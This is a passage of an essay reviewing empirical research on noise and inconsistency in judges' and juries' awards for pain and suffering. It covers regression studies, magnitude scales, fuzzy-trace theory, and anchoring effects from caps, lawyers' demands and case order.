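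Chang and colleagues distinguish between statistical and legal predictability. Awards are statistically predictable if a regression fits them well. They are legally predictable only if the facts that influence them are relevant to the harm and easy for the parties to find out before they go to court. Medical expenses meet this standard, but the claimant's share of the blame does not, because the parties can't easily predict what share the judge will assign, and its effect in the regression was the opposite of what one would expect.

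Two further details of the injury study limit what it shows about judges. The ratio of pain-and-suffering damages to other damages was similar in all twelve court districts, but strict and generous judges in the same district could cancel each other out. The researchers also left out eighteen claimants in a persistent vegetative state, because judges and scholars may disagree about whether such claimants should receive anything for pain. Including them made little difference to the overall results, but a study measuring noise should keep the cases that judges find most contentious.

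Distress without physical injury is harder to study this way, because medical expenses no longer indicate how bad the harm was. Chang, Hsu and Ho (2016), in *Non-Pecuniary Damages for Defamation, Personal Injury, and Wrongful Death*, extended the Taiwanese work to defamation. The European Court of Human Rights faces a similar difficulty when it compensates people for harms such as unlawful detention. Altwicker-Hámori, Altwicker and Peters (2016), in *Measuring Violations of Human Rights*, identified three considerations in the Court's reasoning: the seriousness of the violation, the applicant's situation and the wider context. They then tested how these relate to the sums awarded, using a regression on 929 cases.

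In *Non-Pecuniary Damages before the European Court of Human Rights*, Fikfak examined thirteen years of awards for killings, torture and other ill-treatment, and arbitrary detention. She summarises her conclusion in the subtitle, "Forget the Victim; it's all about the State". If she is right, one could predict the Court's awards quite well while knowing little about how much the applicant suffered. The Court decides in panels, so an award can't be attributed to any one judge.

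### Isolating the judge

To estimate how much awards depend on the judge, researchers need to know who decided each case, and they need good information about the cases and many cases per judge. They also need courts to assign cases more or less at random. Otherwise a judge who happens to get the cases with the worst injuries will look generous.

Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012), in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, used the random assignment of criminal cases to measure whether the gap between sentences for black and white defendants differs from judge to judge. Random assignment should even out differences between judges' cases, but not perfectly, so the researchers used a computer simulation to allow for chance.

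A similar method would work for damages. Researchers could shuffle the judges' names among the cases thousands of times and calculate each judge's average award after every shuffle. If the real averages vary more than the averages in almost every shuffle, the court has level noise. Researchers could also detect some pattern noise by comparing judges on particular types of claim, such as those for psychological harm.

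Taiwan's district courts assign all cases randomly, which seems ideal for trying this. But the models in both Taiwanese studies described in detail above include the court and not the judge, and the Dutch study has the same limitation. Adding the judges' names to the Taiwanese death cases would not have helped much, because there were only 183 cases in twenty courts, or about nine per court.

Luck alone can make judges' average awards differ when each has decided only a few cases. Suppose all judges are equally generous and awards typically differ from the prediction by a factor of 1.5, as in the death cases. If each judge decides nine cases, their averages will still typically be about 14% away from the common level. With a hundred cases each, the figure falls to about 4%. A judge who is 10% too generous would be impossible to pick out from nine cases but fairly easy to detect from a hundred.

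Settlements can also undermine random assignment. If parties settle when they dislike the judge they are assigned, the cases that each judge finally decides are no longer a random selection. Researchers can guard against this by following every claim from the day of assignment, including those that settle.

### Is 60% of the variation random?

Critics of pain-and-suffering damages sometimes say that 60% of the variation is random. *Why Tort Plaintiffs Bluff When They Claim Damages* (Sebok, 2001), a column for the legal website FindLaw, cites "one study" as finding that 60% of the amount follows "a purely random pattern", but does not name the study or describe its sample or method.

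The claim probably comes from a regression with an R² of about 40%, and someone later described the unexplained 60% as "random". The regression may be from Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein's (1989) work on American jury verdicts, but nothing in the column confirms this. According to Zhou's *Determinants of Noneconomic Damages in Medical Malpractice Settlements and Litigations* (2010), they sorted verdicts from Florida and Kansas City by severity of injury on a nine-point scale. Juries gave the least for minor temporary injuries and the most for catastrophic permanent ones, but a lot of unexplained variation remained within each level.

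The claim confuses unexplained variation with random variation. A regression on court records can measure only unexplained variation, so measuring random variation takes a noise audit. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, point out that archives usually record only a few facts about each case, so studies based on them may underestimate how much of the variation the evidence could explain.

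The unexplained share also varies greatly between studies. According to Zhou, several American studies explained between half and two-thirds of the variation in awards with only a handful of facts, leaving between a third and a half unexplained. In Zhou's own data on malpractice claims in Texas, the victim's economic loss was the best single predictor but explained only 26% of the variation in payment size. In the Taiwanese death cases, the unexplained share was 46% or 14%, depending on the sample. No single percentage describes pain-and-suffering awards in general. The American figures mostly concern juries, so they are only a comparison for what judges do.

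Sebok's column gives a more telling example from David Leebron's research on compensation for what people suffer just before they die in an accident. Awards for the victims of one Korean Air Lines disaster ranged from nothing to $1.4 million. The passengers died together and in much the same way, so these awards are close to many decisions on the same case. The evidence about each person's last minutes may have differed, but it is hard to believe that it differed enough to explain that range.

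### Claims that never reach judgment

Most claims settle, and the ones that don't are unusual. If both sides expect a court to award about £20,000, they can save legal costs by settling for a similar figure. Cases reach judgment more often when the two sides expect very different results. Claims that are hard to value are therefore likely to be overrepresented among judged cases, and judges may well disagree more about them than about ordinary claims. A study of judgments can therefore exaggerate the noise a typical claimant would face, even if it measures the noise in judged cases perfectly.

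Zhou's Texas data include settlements as well as trials. Claimants whose cases went to a verdict were 21% less likely to receive non-pecuniary damages than those who settled earlier. The data cover only claims in which the defendants paid at least $10,000, so cases that claimants lost outright don't explain the difference. But going to trial may not have caused it either, because claims with weak evidence of suffering may be harder to settle.

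Studies also miss unpublished cases. Dutch courts decided 1,310 sexual-crime cases in the year that the 241 claims came from, but the researchers could use only the judgments put online. Many American studies rely on commercial services that collect verdicts from lawyers. Diamond and Salerno report that when other researchers compared a group of these services with official court data from 2005, the services over-represented large awards.

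The mix of cases can also change over time, which can make a simple trend misleading. Fung, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods*, analysed 74,188 American jury verdicts and settlements from 2009 to 2024. Their figures are for total payments, including medical costs and lost earnings, so they do not measure noise in non-pecuniary awards. With 2009 set at 100 and ordinary inflation removed, payments appeared to reach 1,012 by 2024, but the figure was 317 after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of cases in the data. Fewer cases were reaching a verdict or settlement, and those that did were more serious and more complex.

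Measures of spread can be distorted in the same way. If minor claims stop reaching the courts, the remaining injuries will be more alike and the relative spread of awards will probably shrink, even if judges decide cases as they did before. If a country introduced a table of amounts at the same time, people could easily attribute the smaller spread to the table.

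## Do judges disagree about the injury or about the money?

Suppose one judge awards £20,000 for a badly healed ankle fracture and another awards £60,000 for the same injury. The second judge may believe the claimant is in much more pain than the first does. Or they may agree about the pain and the limp, and differ only over how much money these are worth. It is rarely possible to tell from court records which explanation is right, because the judgment usually ends in a single sum.

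Setting an award can be divided into two steps, deciding how bad the injury is and then turning that assessment into money. Judges can disagree at either step, and the remedies differ. If they disagree about the injury, fuller medical evidence or a common list of questions might help. More medical evidence won't help if they disagree only about the money, because they then need a shared idea of what an injury of a given severity is worth.

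Real judges may not assess the injury first. An experienced judge might have a figure in mind before finishing the medical report. But researchers can ask about the injury and the money separately and see which answer is harder to predict.

### The same injuries before judges and jurors

Wissler and colleagues did this with judges, lawyers and jurors in Illinois and New York. They used short summaries of 62 injuries and gave each respondent two of them. The respondents rated the pain, mental suffering, disability and disfigurement that each injury involved, and then named an award for general damages. The researchers built regression models to predict how severe people considered an injury and how much they awarded for it. The final models accounted for these shares of the variation:

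| | Severity of the injury | Size of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 69% | 42% |
| Jurors | 72% | 23% |

Judges and jurors were about equally predictable when they assessed severity. Both were less predictable when they set an amount of money, but the drop was 27 percentage points for judges and 49 for jurors. Much of the unpredictability in awards therefore seems to come from turning severity into money, which judges seem to do better than jurors.

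Experience with damages is the obvious explanation for the judges' advantage, but the study can't confirm it, because judges also differ from jurors in education, income and much else.

The researchers also averaged the judges' answers for each injury and found a correlation of 0.88 between the mean severity rating and the mean award. Judges as a group gave larger awards for the injuries they considered worse, which is good evidence of vertical equity. It is much weaker evidence of horizontal equity, because averaging hides the differences between strict and generous judges.

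The percentages in the table also don't measure agreement between judges directly, because the unexplained part mixes noise with whatever the models left out, as it does in the regressions on court records. The figures for severity could also be high even if judges disagreed about the injuries. Suppose a model predicts a judge's view of overall severity from the same judge's ratings of pain and disability. One judge might consider a back injury agonising and very severe, and another might consider it uncomfortable and fairly mild. Both would fit the model perfectly. To the extent that the models relied on such ratings, the 69% shows that judges combine the elements of an injury in similar ways, not that they see the same injury alike.

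Ratings on a fixed scale have a limited range, whereas one award can be fifty times another, and a few huge awards can make a regression in dollars fit badly. This difference alone could explain some of the drop from 69% to 42%, but it can't easily explain why the drop was so much larger for jurors, who used the same scales for the same injuries.

The summaries were also thin. In court, judges see the claimant give evidence, read conflicting medical reports and decide whether anyone is exaggerating. A summary that simply states the injury removes those occasions for disagreement, so judges in real cases may disagree about severity more than these judges did. They may disagree less about the money, because they get help that the summaries didn't provide, such as earlier awards and argument from both sides. The study shows that conversion into money is an important source of variation, but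 we can't tell from its percentages how much of the variation in real judgments comes from assessing severity and how much from converting it into money.

### Scales with and without a reference point

Psychologists' explanation of why the second step is difficult starts with two kinds of scale. A category scale has a top and a bottom, with words attached to some of its points, such as a pain scale from zero (none) to six (unbearable). A magnitude scale has a meaningful zero but no top. Money is a magnitude scale, and so is loudness when listeners may rate it with any number they like.

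People can use a magnitude scale consistently if they share a modulus, or agreed reference point. An experimenter might play a tone and tell everyone to call its loudness 10. Listeners who find the next tone twice as loud will then call it 20. Without a shared modulus, each listener has to invent one. In an example from an essay on the website Read the Sequences, one person rates two sounds 10 and 15. Another person who rates the first sound 100 will probably rate the second about 150. The two listeners agree on the ratio, but their numbers differ tenfold. When people rate only one sound, nearly all the variation in their answers comes from the reference points they happened to choose.

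The same thing could happen with damages. Suppose three judges agree that the severity of three injuries is 2, 4 and 6 out of 10. Each judge awards a fixed amount per point, but the amount differs from judge to judge.

| | Injury rated 2 | Injury rated 4 | Injury rated 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge D, £5,000 a point | £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Judge E, £10,000 a point | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
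| Judge F, £30,000 a point | £60,000 | £120,000 | £180,000 |
| Mean award | £30,000 | £60,000 | £90,000 |

Every claimant would get six times as much from Judge F as from Judge D, although the judges agree completely about the injuries. Severity accounts for only about 22% of the variance in the nine awards, but the mean award for each claimant has a correlation of 1 with severity. Individual judges' awards can therefore differ very widely even when average severity and average awards have a correlation of 0.88.

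In a noise audit, all the disagreement in this example would count as level noise once the awards were converted to logarithms, because Judge F always awards three times as much as Judge E. A court could easily correct it by dividing each award by that judge's own average, which would give all three judges the same results: 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

Real judges may not keep to one rate. A judge might settle on £10,000 a point in one case and £25,000 in the next, depending on which figures came to mind. The variation would then look more like occasion noise, and correcting each judge's average would not remove it. Wissler and colleagues asked each respondent about only two injuries, which is too few to show how steady any one judge's rate is.

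Sunstein restated the theory in 2025 and applied it to law in general. He argues that judgments on a magnitude scale without a modulus vary widely, even when there is no reason to think people disagree about anything meaningful. His possible examples include awards for libel, sexual harassment, pain and suffering, and lost enjoyment of life. He says only that money "might" operate as a magnitude scale in some settings. English judges can refer to a scale of past awards, which is something like a modulus, so the theory should describe them less well than it describes American jurors.

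Sunstein adds that theories of optimal deterrence might reduce the noise, although many policymakers don't accept them. Under these theories, courts calculate the award. For example, if only half of all injured people obtain compensation, a wrongdoer should pay twice the harm in each successful case. The problem remains for pain, because someone must still put a sum on the harm before doubling it.

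### Shared outrage, erratic dollars

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from the research on punitive damages mentioned earlier. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) describes an experiment in which 899 people eligible for jury service judged personal injury cases against companies whose products had hurt someone. The researchers collected judgments of how outrageous the company's behaviour was, how severely it deserved punishment, and how many dollars it should pay. The first two used category scales, with the outrage scale running from zero ("completely acceptable") to six ("absolutely outrageous").

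A computer then sorted the answers into imaginary juries of six or twelve people and took the median member's answer as each jury's verdict. One jury's verdict on the category scales predicted another's well, even when the juries were made up entirely of men, women, rich people, poor people or members of one race. But the juries diverged in the dollar amounts they awarded. According to Sunstein, a jury that rated a case at four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

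Agreement was limited even on the category scales. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a version of the research that the same three authors wrote for lawyers, notes that people agreed more about the order of the cases than about the exact ratings. People who saw a case on its own also tended to place it near the middle of the scale, which made it harder to separate serious cases from mild ones. The paper treats this as a modest source of arbitrariness compared with the use of dollars, but it could still matter in court, where a judge or jury normally decides one case at a time.

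They also responded to research on real punitive awards, which found that the logarithm of an award is fairly predictable from the facts of the case. They accepted this but replied that plaintiffs and defendants care about the amount in dollars. A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of three may look accurate on a logarithmic scale and still leave a company unsure whether it will pay $1 million or $9 million.

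Some of the variation in dollars was meaningful. The company's size strongly affected the awards but had little or no effect on how outrageous people found its behaviour or how severely they wanted to punish it. This makes sense because a sum that would hurt a small firm may be trivial to a large one, so someone who wants to punish both equally has to make the large one pay more. People can therefore bring new considerations to the second step, and an award isn't simply a severity rating in less reliable units.

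The imaginary juries in the original experiment never discussed their cases. In a later study, about 3,000 people did discuss cases, in groups of six. The groups' dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median member's earlier figure, and 27% of them were at least as high as the highest figure any member had given before the discussion. Exxon, which had an obvious interest in limiting punitive damages, paid for the original experiment. The paper discloses this and states that Exxon bore no responsibility for the conclusions.

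### From punishing companies to compensating pain

The three researchers believed their results applied well beyond punitive damages. They wrote that it was "reasonable to infer" a similar problem in awards for pain and suffering, and referred to judges as well as juries. In 2024 Sunstein wrote that the same was true of other damages "in all likelihood". Both claims were worded as inferences, since the experiment included no judges and asked nobody to compensate a claimant.

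There are good reasons to expect less noise when judges compensate pain than in the punitive awards. English and American law normally don't allow the defendant's size to affect compensation, which removes one source of disagreement about the sum. Injury claims also come with figures that are at least partly connected to the harm, such as medical bills and lost wages, and judges know about other awards. Wissler and colleagues studied judges and compensation, and their results fit this expectation. The judges' awards were harder to predict than their judgments of severity, but the difference was much smaller than it was for jurors. Judges therefore do seem to disagree more about the money than about the injury, but the extreme scatter in the punitive awards is a poor guide to how much more.

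A deeper objection is that judges can give the same rating while disagreeing about the injury. Two judges might both rate the loss of a hand at five out of six, even though one thinks the claimant's life is ruined and the other thinks it is a serious loss to which most people adapt. A category scale offers only a few answers, so it can hide a disagreement that appears when the judges set amounts of money. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about money is really disagreement about the injury.

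Judges can also disagree on principle about the money. One may think that damages should buy comforts that make the claimant's life easier, and another that they should reflect the gravity of what happened. These judges could rate an injury identically and still have good reasons for different awards. Lawyers may well think a higher court should decide between the two views, but a judge who follows either one is not picking an arbitrary reference point.

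### Looking for a number that fits

A rival account assumes that people do not choose dollar amounts arbitrarily. In *From Meaning to Money*, Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018) criticize earlier research for treating the way people use the dollar scale as "possibly meaningless" instead of studying it. They tested a model of jurors' decisions that Hans and Reyna proposed in 2011.

The model comes from fuzzy-trace theory, the idea that people store information in two forms at once. One is verbatim, the exact words and numbers, and the other is gist, the general meaning, which people rely on more when they make judgments. Someone who hears that a patient had eleven operations may soon forget the number but remember that the treatment was an ordeal.

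On this account, a juror first decides whether the claimant deserves any damages. If so, the juror forms a rough idea of whether the award should be low, high or, more vaguely, somewhere in the middle, based on how severe the injury seems. The juror then looks for a number that fits. It may come from everyday life, where most people think of a dollar as low and a million dollars as high, or from the case, such as the medical costs or the sum the lawyer requested. The order isn't rigid, since a juror's view of the injury may also affect how much blame the defendant seems to deserve.

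Hans and Reyna first compared the model with existing research. They expected many awards to be round numbers, because people can express a rough idea more easily with a round number than with an exact one, and this is what they found. The Taiwanese judges' awards in fatal accident cases were also often round numbers. But people who reach a figure in another way may round it too, so round numbers don't distinguish this model from its rivals.

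A 2015 experiment by Reyna, Hans and colleagues was a better test. Participants read about a trial over a car accident, then read a figure suggested by the jury's foreman. In some versions, the foreman related the figure to something that gives a sense of what money is worth, such as the national median annual income. In others, the same figure was described as the cost of renovating a courtroom. Awards varied less when the figure was meaningful than when it was meaningless or absent.

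The foreman's remark also described the figure as either small or large. Calling it small should push awards up, because people who want to give a substantial award will then go higher. The description had this effect only with the meaningless numbers. People who had a meaningful number seem to have judged for themselves whether it was large.

Hans and colleagues followed this with an experiment on 154 lay people, who recommended damages for pain and suffering in one injury case. Some saw no reference number, and the others saw a small or large one, either an income figure or the cost of courtroom renovations. A large income figure raised awards and a small one lowered them, but awards did not differ significantly between people who saw large and small renovation costs. The analysis controlled for what participants thought of both parties and how much they wanted to punish the defendant.

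Participants also classified their awards as low, medium or high. The medium awards varied most, as the model predicts for the vague middle category. Perceived suffering was connected to the size of the award, but it did not help predict that size once the chosen category was taken into account.

That last result is not decisive, because people were classifying awards they had chosen themselves. Someone who picked $500,000 for another reason might then have called it high. The experiment also had only about thirty people for each of the five versions of the case (no number, two meaningful numbers and two meaningless ones), too few to rule out a modest effect of the renovation costs. In other experiments, irrelevant numbers have changed awards.

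Participants' skill with numbers predicted neither the size of their awards nor how much the awards varied. The more numerate participants reported more difficulty choosing an exact figure. If judges are similar, training them in arithmetic would not make their awards more consistent. However, none of the participants in these experiments was a judge, and a judge may have a firmer sense of what counts as a low award for a broken leg.

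### What each account would have courts do

On both accounts, people need help converting an injury into money, but the kind of help differs. If the problem is a missing reference point, a court can take the conversion away from the person who assesses the injury. Sunstein and colleagues proposed that juries rate a case on a category scale, or rank it among sample cases, and that a formula then convert the result into dollars. The formula could come from surveys of the whole population or from experts. They had serious doubts about caps and simple multipliers, but were more favourable to firmer control by judges, provided that the judges worked from schedules of amounts or comparable cases.

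These proposals concerned punitive damages and juries, but a court could use the same method for its judges' awards for pain. Two judges who gave an injury the same rating would then have to award the same sum. Noise in the ratings would still produce noise in the awards. At £10,000 a point, a judge who rated an injury at four instead of six would award £20,000 less. Judges who knew the formula could also choose whichever rating gave the award they wanted. Their disagreement about money would then be recorded as disagreement about injuries.

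Hans and colleagues would let jurors choose the sum but give them numbers that help show what is large and what is small. For judges, this would mean providing a benchmark but no formula. Judges would remain free to respond to an unusual case, but more noise would remain than with a formula.

The accounts also differ on what makes a reference number useful. A modulus can be arbitrary. In an experiment on loudness, it makes little difference whether the first tone counts as 10 or 50, as long as everyone uses the same number. By analogy, a legislature could fix the award for a simple broken wrist at £5,000 or £15,000 and get equally consistent awards for other injuries. But if Hans and Reyna are right, the number has to make sense to the person using it. Judges who thought £5,000 absurdly low might depart from it, each by a different amount. The experiments on meaningful numbers don't settle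 this, because they supplied incomes and building costs rather than awards for other injuries.

A third difference is where the noise should be greatest. On a magnitude scale, the widest gaps in money should occur among the most serious cases. Sunstein's illustration fits this pattern, with awards from $1 million to $100 million for a case rated six. Hans and Reyna instead expect the greatest uncertainty about awards that seem neither low nor high. A court would focus its help on catastrophic injuries if it accepted the first account and on moderate ones if it accepted the second. The experiment with 154 people supports the second, but it used only one case, so it couldn't compare moderate injuries with catastrophic ones.

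Both accounts predict that a past award for a similar injury should help, because it fixes a point on the scale and has a meaning that a judge can grasp. But whoever selects the benchmark also influences how generous awards will be. A year's income and a lifetime's earnings are both meaningful sums, but if one judge hears the first and another hears the second, their awards may differ more than if neither had heard any number.

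## Which irrelevant numbers and facts change an award?

When judges struggle to turn an injury into money, they may rely on whatever number is available. Psychologists call a number an anchor if it pulls a later numerical judgment towards itself, even when it is irrelevant. Rachlinski and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had students spin a wheel rigged to stop at 20 or 65, then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Students who got 65 gave much higher estimates than those who got 20.

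### How an anchor works

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. According to a later theory, selective accessibility, considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. If someone asks whether the average college textbook costs more than $7,163.52, people think of expensive textbooks before they reject the figure, and still have those books in mind when they make their own estimate. A judge who hears a demand for £1 million might likewise dwell on the worst features of the injury and see it as more serious.

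According to Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's scale-distortion theory, mentioning a number changes how large a given sum seems to the judge, but not how bad the injury seems. Their raccoon experiment, described earlier, changed people's estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds but not their idea of how big a giraffe is. Similarly, £20,000 may seem a substantial award until someone mentions £300,000. The judge then needs a larger sum to express the same view of the injury.

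Researchers can compare these theories by asking for a severity rating as well as an award. A high anchor should raise both if anchors work through selective accessibility, but only the award if they distort the scale. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, cite a 1996 experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which larger demands raised awards without changing how severe participants thought the harm was, which fits scale distortion. But after reviewing the research as a whole, they conclude that the evidence favours neither theory and that each may explain some cases. None of the legal experiments they reviewed was designed to test scale distortion.

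### Reminding judges of a cap

Some legislatures and courts cap non-pecuniary damages. A high cap could act as an anchor and raise small awards, even though in principle a cap affects only awards that would otherwise exceed it. Rachlinski and colleagues tested this with 115 Canadian trial judges at conferences in 2010, 2011 and 2013. The Supreme Court of Canada set a cap of $100,000 in 1978 and linked it to inflation, so the judges knew that the cap existed but probably didn't know its exact current amount.

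The judges read about a thirty-one-year-old programmer injured by a delivery driver. Four years later he still had a stiff neck, headaches that were sometimes debilitating, and a left hand that went numb after a few hours at a computer. The pain left him tired and short-tempered with his children. The delivery company admitted liability and the parties had settled his financial losses, so the judges only had to value his pain and suffering. The researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000. Some judges were also reminded that the award could not exceed the cap and were told its exact amount, which was between $332,236 and $367,160 depending on the year.

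| Who gave the reminder | Median without reminder (judges) | Median with reminder (judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant (2010) | $45,000 (19) | $100,000 (26) |
| Claimant (2011) | $87,500 (14) | $97,500 (22) |
| Nobody in particular (2013) | $55,000 (15) | $60,000 (16) |
| All three years | $57,500 (48) | $85,000 (64) |

Overall, the reminder raised the median award by almost half. The effect came almost entirely from the 2010 version, in which the defendant mentioned the cap. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that mentioning it may have made the defendant seem to fear a very large award, which would make the injury look more serious. The same remark from a claimant would seem self-interested.

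Judges who were reminded of the cap gave about the same median award whether the reminder came from the defendant or the claimant. Without the reminder, the median award for the same file was $45,000 in 2010 but $87,500 in 2011. Each version went to a different year's judges, and the groups were small, so the 2011 judges may have been more generous. The experiment is good evidence that mentioning a cap can raise awards, but weaker evidence that it matters who mentions it.

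The researchers also gave a similar case to 65 newly elected judges in New York, which has no such cap. They told some of the judges to suppose that a $750,000 cap applied to transport companies. The median award was $250,000 with the cap and $100,000 without it, and nobody awarded more than $750,000. This result is harder to defend than the Canadian one because the imaginary cap depended on the type of defendant, not on the injury. A Canadian judge might argue that Canada's cap marks the top of the legal scale and so helps to place lesser injuries on it.

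Both experiments concern the size of awards. Rachlinski and colleagues report the median award for each of these groups but not the spread of awards, so their results don't show whether judges who saw the cap agreed with one another more or less than judges who did not.

### Other numbers that influence judges

In an earlier experiment by the same team, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured claimant. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of claim in federal court. Nearly all rejected the motion, but the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among those who had not. In another experiment, judges awarded less if they knew the claimant had been willing to settle for $175,000, and more if they knew the claimant would not accept less than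 $10 million. The law forbids judges to use what they learn in settlement talks, and the file included a reminder of this.

The largest effect came in a case about emotional distress alone. A supervisor had used racial insults against a Mexican-American administrative assistant and fired her when she complained. She found another job immediately, so the judges had only her mental anguish to compensate. She testified that a similar claimant had won damages on a "court TV show". The median award was $6,250 among administrative law judges who heard no figure for the television award and $50,000 among those who heard it was $415,300. Asking judges to explain their awards did not reduce the effect. In a later experiment, which also tested comparison awards, a low television figure reduced awards, but the effect of a high one was doubtful.

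The judges could have learned something from most of these numbers. A defendant who files a motion to dismiss may sincerely believe that the claim is small, and a claimant's settlement demand may reflect how badly the injury has affected daily life. But in a German experiment, judges rolled two dice before sentencing an imaginary robber, and the total influenced the sentence even though it had no bearing on the case. Results like this call for caution, because *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a general review that combines 2,601 results from anchoring research, finds a large effect overall but a smaller one or none for random numbers. A plausible sum of money probably influences judges more than a meaningless number does.

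Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 results from 29 legal experiments on damages, prison sentences and other numerical decisions. About a quarter of the 8,549 participants were judges, lawyers or law students. Seeing an anchor moved people's answers towards it by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with seeing none. The estimate fell to 0.40 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found little effect. At the corrected estimate, if the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw an anchor would give an answer closer to it than about two-thirds of those who saw none.

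Legal professionals were somewhat less susceptible to anchors than lay people (0.49 against 0.64 before the correction), but chance could explain the difference. Irrelevant anchors had almost as much effect as relevant ones. Experience on the bench may help a little, but nothing in these results suggests that it makes judges immune.

### What lawyers ask for

The most common anchor for judges and juries is probably the claimant's own demand. American states differ on whether a lawyer may suggest a sum to the jury and how the lawyer may justify it. *Time Is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017) reports that 24 states let the lawyer name a sum and support it with a per-day or per-hour calculation, known as a per diem argument. Nine allow the sum but not the calculation, and four allow neither. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected per diem arguments because they create "an illusion of certainty".

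Campbell and colleagues tested both tactics on 732 people who watched a forty-minute video of a malpractice trial. A doctor had not ordered a scan for a patient with back pain. The patient was now permanently disabled and could expect to live another nine and a half years. One group heard the lawyer ask for $5 million. Another heard that the patient would spend 4,979,520 minutes in pain. A third heard both, with the lawyer asking for a dollar a minute, and a fourth heard neither. Participants who found the doctor negligent then set damages for pain and suffering.

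| What the lawyer said | Mean award | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $473,489 | $710,552 | about 150% |
| Minutes only | $714,317 | $1,119,861 | about 157% |
| $5 million only | $1,887,500 | $1,702,147 | about 90% |
| $5 million and minutes | $2,042,006 | $1,835,123 | about 90% |

The demand for $5 million greatly increased awards, but the nearly identical number of minutes had no statistically significant effect on them. Scale distortion would predict this, because a count of minutes shouldn't change what a dollar seems to be worth. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* likewise finds weaker or no effects when the anchor measures something different from the judgment. But Campbell and colleagues estimated that the minutes added about $196,000 to awards, so there may have been an effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The minutes also made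 participants more likely to find the doctor negligent (59% against 51%), although the length of the patient's suffering has no bearing on whether the doctor was careless.

The demand also made awards vary less in proportion to their size, but more in dollars. The proportional variation fell partly because everyone who heard a demand heard the same one. In real courts, lawyers for similar claimants ask for different sums.

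The same sum can have different effects depending on how a lawyer expresses it. McAuliff and Bornstein (2010), in *All anchors are not created equal*, gave 180 potential jurors a case in which the claimant had been in pain for two years. The lawyer asked for $175,000, $10 an hour, $240 a day, $7,300 a month or no particular amount, depending on the version. The first four requests come to almost exactly the same total. Jurors awarded more when the lawyer asked for $175,000 or $10 an hour than when the lawyer asked for $7,300 a month or named no amount. Awards also varied more with the hourly request than with the monthly one. Jurors may have compared the requests to wages, so that $10 an hour seemed modest and $7,300 a month seemed high.

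Courts seem to award more when claimants ask for more, but we can't tell why from the records. *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?*, a study of awards for deaths caused by medical negligence, found a correlation of 0.84 between the sums claimed and awarded. As with the Dutch crime victims discussed earlier, lawyers may have asked for more because the loss was worse. Courts awarded only about 18% of the claim on average, and an extra €100,000 claimed was associated with less than €7,000 more awarded. Even if anchoring explained the whole relationship, a lawyer would have to inflate a claim enormously to gain much.

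### When anchors cause noise and when they cause bias

Suppose judges would award £40,000 for an injury if nobody mentioned a figure, and a demand typically moves the award one-fifth of the way towards the amount demanded. Three claimants with identical injuries could then receive the following awards.

| | First award | Second award | Third award | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
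| Demands of £60,000, £100,000 and £200,000 | £44,000 | £52,000 | £72,000 | £56,000 | about £11,800 |
| Every demand is £120,000 | £56,000 | £56,000 | £56,000 | £56,000 | £0 |
| Every demand is £120,000, but judges differ in how far it pulls them | £40,000 | £56,000 | £72,000 | £56,000 | about £13,100 |

In every row, the lawyers' demands bias awards upwards, raising the average by £16,000 over what the judges would otherwise have awarded. In the first row they also make awards unequal, because each claimant's award depends on how much the lawyer asked for. When all lawyers ask for the same sum, that inequality disappears but the bias remains. In the last row, the judges respond differently to the demand, with one ignoring it and another moving two-fifths of the way towards it.

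A noise audit that gives every judge the same file would detect only the disagreement in the last row. To detect the inequality in the first row, the organisers would have to give judges versions of the file with different demands.

A cap can cause either problem. It may raise all small awards together if every judge has the exact amount in mind. If lawyers mention it in only some cases, similar claimants will get different sums. In the Canadian experiment, judges who were reminded of the cap awarded different sums from judges who were not.

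One remedy is to keep irrelevant numbers away from the person who sets the award. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that a judge who has overseen settlement talks should leave the award to someone else. They also suggest that the defendant name a competing figure. Bystranowski and colleagues found that a competing figure weakened the effect of anchors in experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, but not in experiments that compared high anchors with low ones.

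### Order, mood and time of day

A judge may also carry a number over from the previous case. A judge who has just awarded £300,000 for paralysis might find £5,000 too little for a broken wrist. Or the wrist might seem trivial by comparison and receive less, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Either would produce occasion noise, because the judge would have valued the same injury differently on another day.

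Rachlinski and colleagues tested for anchoring and contrast in prison sentences, not damages. They asked judges to sentence two unrelated offenders, one for a minor crime and one for manslaughter, and varied the order. New American military judges gave an average of 1.15 years for threatening someone with an unloaded gun when they decided that case first, and 1.61 years when they decided it after the manslaughter case. For manslaughter, they gave 8.52 years when it came first and 6.65 when it came second. Each sentence moved toward the other, which shows anchoring rather than contrast. Among judges in Arizona and the Netherlands, order changed the sentence for the minor crime but had no clear effect on the sentence for manslaughter.

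If damages work the same way, the judge's previous decision affects small claims the most. Criminal sentences may be a poor guide to damages, though, because the law often sets a maximum sentence for each crime but usually doesn't limit damages. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, other research on order has generally examined the order of evidence within a single case rather than the order of cases.

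The best-known evidence on time of day comes from parole hearings in Israel. Prisoners won about 20% of the cases heard just before lunch and 60% of the first cases afterwards. The researchers attributed the difference to the judges' hunger or tiredness. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, so the prisoners heard before lunch may have had weaker cases. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest only that mood may affect experts' susceptibility to anchors less than other people's.

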